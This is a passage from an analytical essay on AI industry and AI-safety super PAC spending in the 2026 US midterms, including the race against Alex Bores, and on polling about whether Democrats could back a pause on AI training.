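Totals differ because trackers classify groups differently. Stan cites one that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses another that counted $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The industry side favored Republicans, spending $18.5 million on them and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

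So a Democrat who wanted to regulate AI could expect at least as much help as opposition. One who moved from supporting audits to supporting a pause might lose some of that help and still face the same opponents. As Gage describes their aims, none of these networks was campaigning for a pause, and Public First gets much of its money from a company that a pause would stop from training its next model.

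### The campaign against Alex Bores

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in Congress. The Manhattan district has the highest income per person in the country. In an early attack ad, opponents argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026).

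Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and his supporters spent about $15 million, Stan reported. Sledge analyzed federal records and found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on the contest, 42 percent of their primary spending. Stan's figures add up to about $1.8 million more, probably because they include spending by the crypto investor Chris Larsen. Larsen's separate super PAC had spent nearly $2 million on Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

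Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). Bores had nearly twice as much outside money behind him as against him, so his loss is weak evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the race didn't test whether voters preferred a candidate who cared about it. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took that as a sign the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat.

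Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is some consolation for the cause, but other politicians will mainly remember that he lost. An attack fund can influence Congress without winning races if it makes members fear being targeted next.

Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group had received no new donations in the third quarter. But three sets of donors supplied $75 million of its money and could do so again, and the group promises to return in 2028.

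The industry also attacked Bores over a law that lets companies keep training. A Democrat who already supports laws like his might therefore risk little more by supporting a pause. The risk is greater for Democrats whom the industry still supports. In May, Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The network evidently tolerates some kinds of regulation, but it is very unlikely to tolerate a pause.

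### Where the money won and lost in November

After the Bores race, the super PACs became more cautious. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing candidates who are sure to win can earn a group goodwill and improve its record, but it rarely changes who wins.

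The following figures come from Stan, Gage and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
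| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Public First for Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |

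Party explains these results better than AI money does. Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Scott Wiener in San Francisco, while most of its Republican candidates lost. In Florida, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety network. All six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed lost, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

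The Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and he lost. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but many things besides AI could.

In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used the industry's support for her opponent against her, calling her "Data Center Darline," and won. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his state senate campaign and also won.

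None of this should much reassure a Democrat in a safe seat. The industry's failures in November show that it couldn't rescue Republicans in a terrible year for them. Most House Democrats have more to fear from a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party and a few million dollars can introduce an unknown challenger to voters. The Bores race was the only full test of that threat, and Bores lost.

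### Donations to the House AI commission

In September, Hakeem Jeffries cited the House Democratic AI commission as proof that his party was acting. Four days later, The Lever published *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, in which Goldstein (2026) reviewed campaign finance records and found that the commission's five members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. To Goldstein, the spending seemed intended to shape the party's response to AI, especially if Democrats won a majority.

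The records show who paid, but the donors' intentions and any effect on the commission are inferences. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them. The Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* reports that Jeffries had chosen mostly moderate, pro-business co-chairs the year before Leading the Future backed one of them. The super PAC could have been rewarding views the co-chair already held.

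"AI-linked" money also comes from people who want opposite things. Valerie Foushee, another co-chair, had more than $1 million in support from groups that Rouhandeh classes as skeptical of AI. She later cosponsored Casar's tax on AI companies and his resolution against a bailout. In June, the commission rejected the draft bill that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Such a block is close to what Leading the Future wants most, so if the industry was trying to buy one, it had not yet succeeded.

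Money could still affect which policies the commission considers. A pause would threaten all the AI companies, including those that fund safety campaigns, so members might avoid it without any donor asking. Personal wealth could have the same effect. Heer wrote in December 2025 that co-chair Josh Gottheimer owned more than $40 million of Microsoft stock, which a pause might make less valuable. A researcher could test whether donations matter by comparing members' positions before and after they received the money, and with the positions of similar Democrats who received none.

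### What voters think about slowing down

Many voters share the fears behind a pause. In a September 2026 poll reported in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17 percent thought it almost certain. Another poll found that 60 percent of voters believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

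In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. Eighty percent, including large majorities of both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question was about accepting some slowdown in exchange for regulation, which is much less than a halt.

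That autumn, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults about something closer to a pause. Sixty-four percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, and "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with. The question also concerned superhuman AI, so a person could give that answer and still be happy for companies to train next year's models.

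Competition with China complicates these results. In the same Gallup survey, nearly four in five people thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, well over half must want both safety rules that slow AI down and an American lead. A politician can promise both with ordinary regulation, but an opponent of a pause would try to make voters choose between safety and the lead.

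People might worry less about losing AI's benefits. Heer cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 43 percent of Americans expected AI to harm them and only 24 percent expected it to help. In the same poll, 58 percent feared that regulation would not go far enough, and 21 percent that it would go too far. But people might respond differently to an ad about a child waiting for a new drug than to a general question about benefits. A proper poll on the Sanders–Casar pause would describe the halt in training, the new department and the possibility that China would continue, then ask how strongly people felt about the pause.

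### Why 56 percent and 1 percent can both be right

Polls on how much AI mattered in November seem to contradict each other. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, Gage reported. But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the main influence for 1 percent, the lowest share for any option it offered (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In October, when The New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue as their most important, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026).

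The difference comes mostly from the questions asked. A voter can call prices, corruption, health care and AI all major factors, but can name only one as the most important. NBC's question also combined AI with data centers, which most voters oppose in their own communities, according to CBS News's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The lower figures matter more for a pause, because a candidate needs people to change their votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district has 300,000 voters and 1 percent of them vote mainly on AI. If they favor a pause by two to one, supporting it gains 2,000 votes and loses 1,000. If the opponent then runs ads about China and lost construction jobs, and these turn away just one in 200 of the other voters, the candidate loses another 1,485 votes. Supporting the pause would then lose the candidate 485 votes overall, even though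 most of the district likes it.

Voters who rank AI low may still want the government to act. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the same Newsweek webinar that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about one particular thing AI had done. A pause might appeal to people who feel that way, but a freeze on electricity rates might too.

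### Did AI help Democrats win?

Most of the analysts who looked closely thought AI had helped Democrats without deciding the election. Hashim concluded that AI had not determined people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin and colleagues thought it had touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

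Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it had counted as defeated had records it rated as favorable to AI. This proves little without the same figure for the Republicans who kept their seats. If 85 percent of all House Republicans had such records, about 13 of the 15 would be expected to have them even if those records had no effect on who lost.

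The local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters think, because they dealt only with data centers. The side opposing data centers won 40 of 41. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centers and unseated Governor Greg Abbott, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Winning on that platform is impressive, though voters were also punishing Republicans over prices and the conflict with Iran.

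Democrats noticed what was working and aired ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). When the possible presidential candidates mentioned technology in press releases, they most often brought up data centers and school phone bans, according to a study by the research group Upswing that Mills and Curi described.

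Democrats can benefit from voters' anger about AI without asking for a pause. A candidate can probably satisfy most voters who dislike AI by attacking a data center, promising lower bills and demanding outside testing. Supporting a pause as well would please the few who care most about catastrophe, many of whom would vote for the Democrat anyway.

### The candidate who said "pause"

Abdul El-Sayed, who called for a pause in September, is the clearest example of a candidate who backed one and won a competitive race.

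White reports that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million backing El-Sayed's opponent, Mike Rogers, and a crypto super PAC spent $810,000. But the AI group also supported Republicans in Maine, Iowa and Kansas, so it may simply have wanted a Republican Senate. The industry's largest network did not attack El-Sayed as a warning to others, as it had Bores, perhaps because by September attacking a critic of AI would have helped the critic.

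His victory shows that a Democrat can call for a pause and still win, at least in an excellent year for the party. Michigan elected a governor on the same day, so comparing his results, county by county, with those of the Democratic nominee for governor might show whether his call for a pause affected his vote. If he did no worse in places that want the OpenAI project's construction jobs, other Democrats would have less reason to think that backing a pause loses votes.
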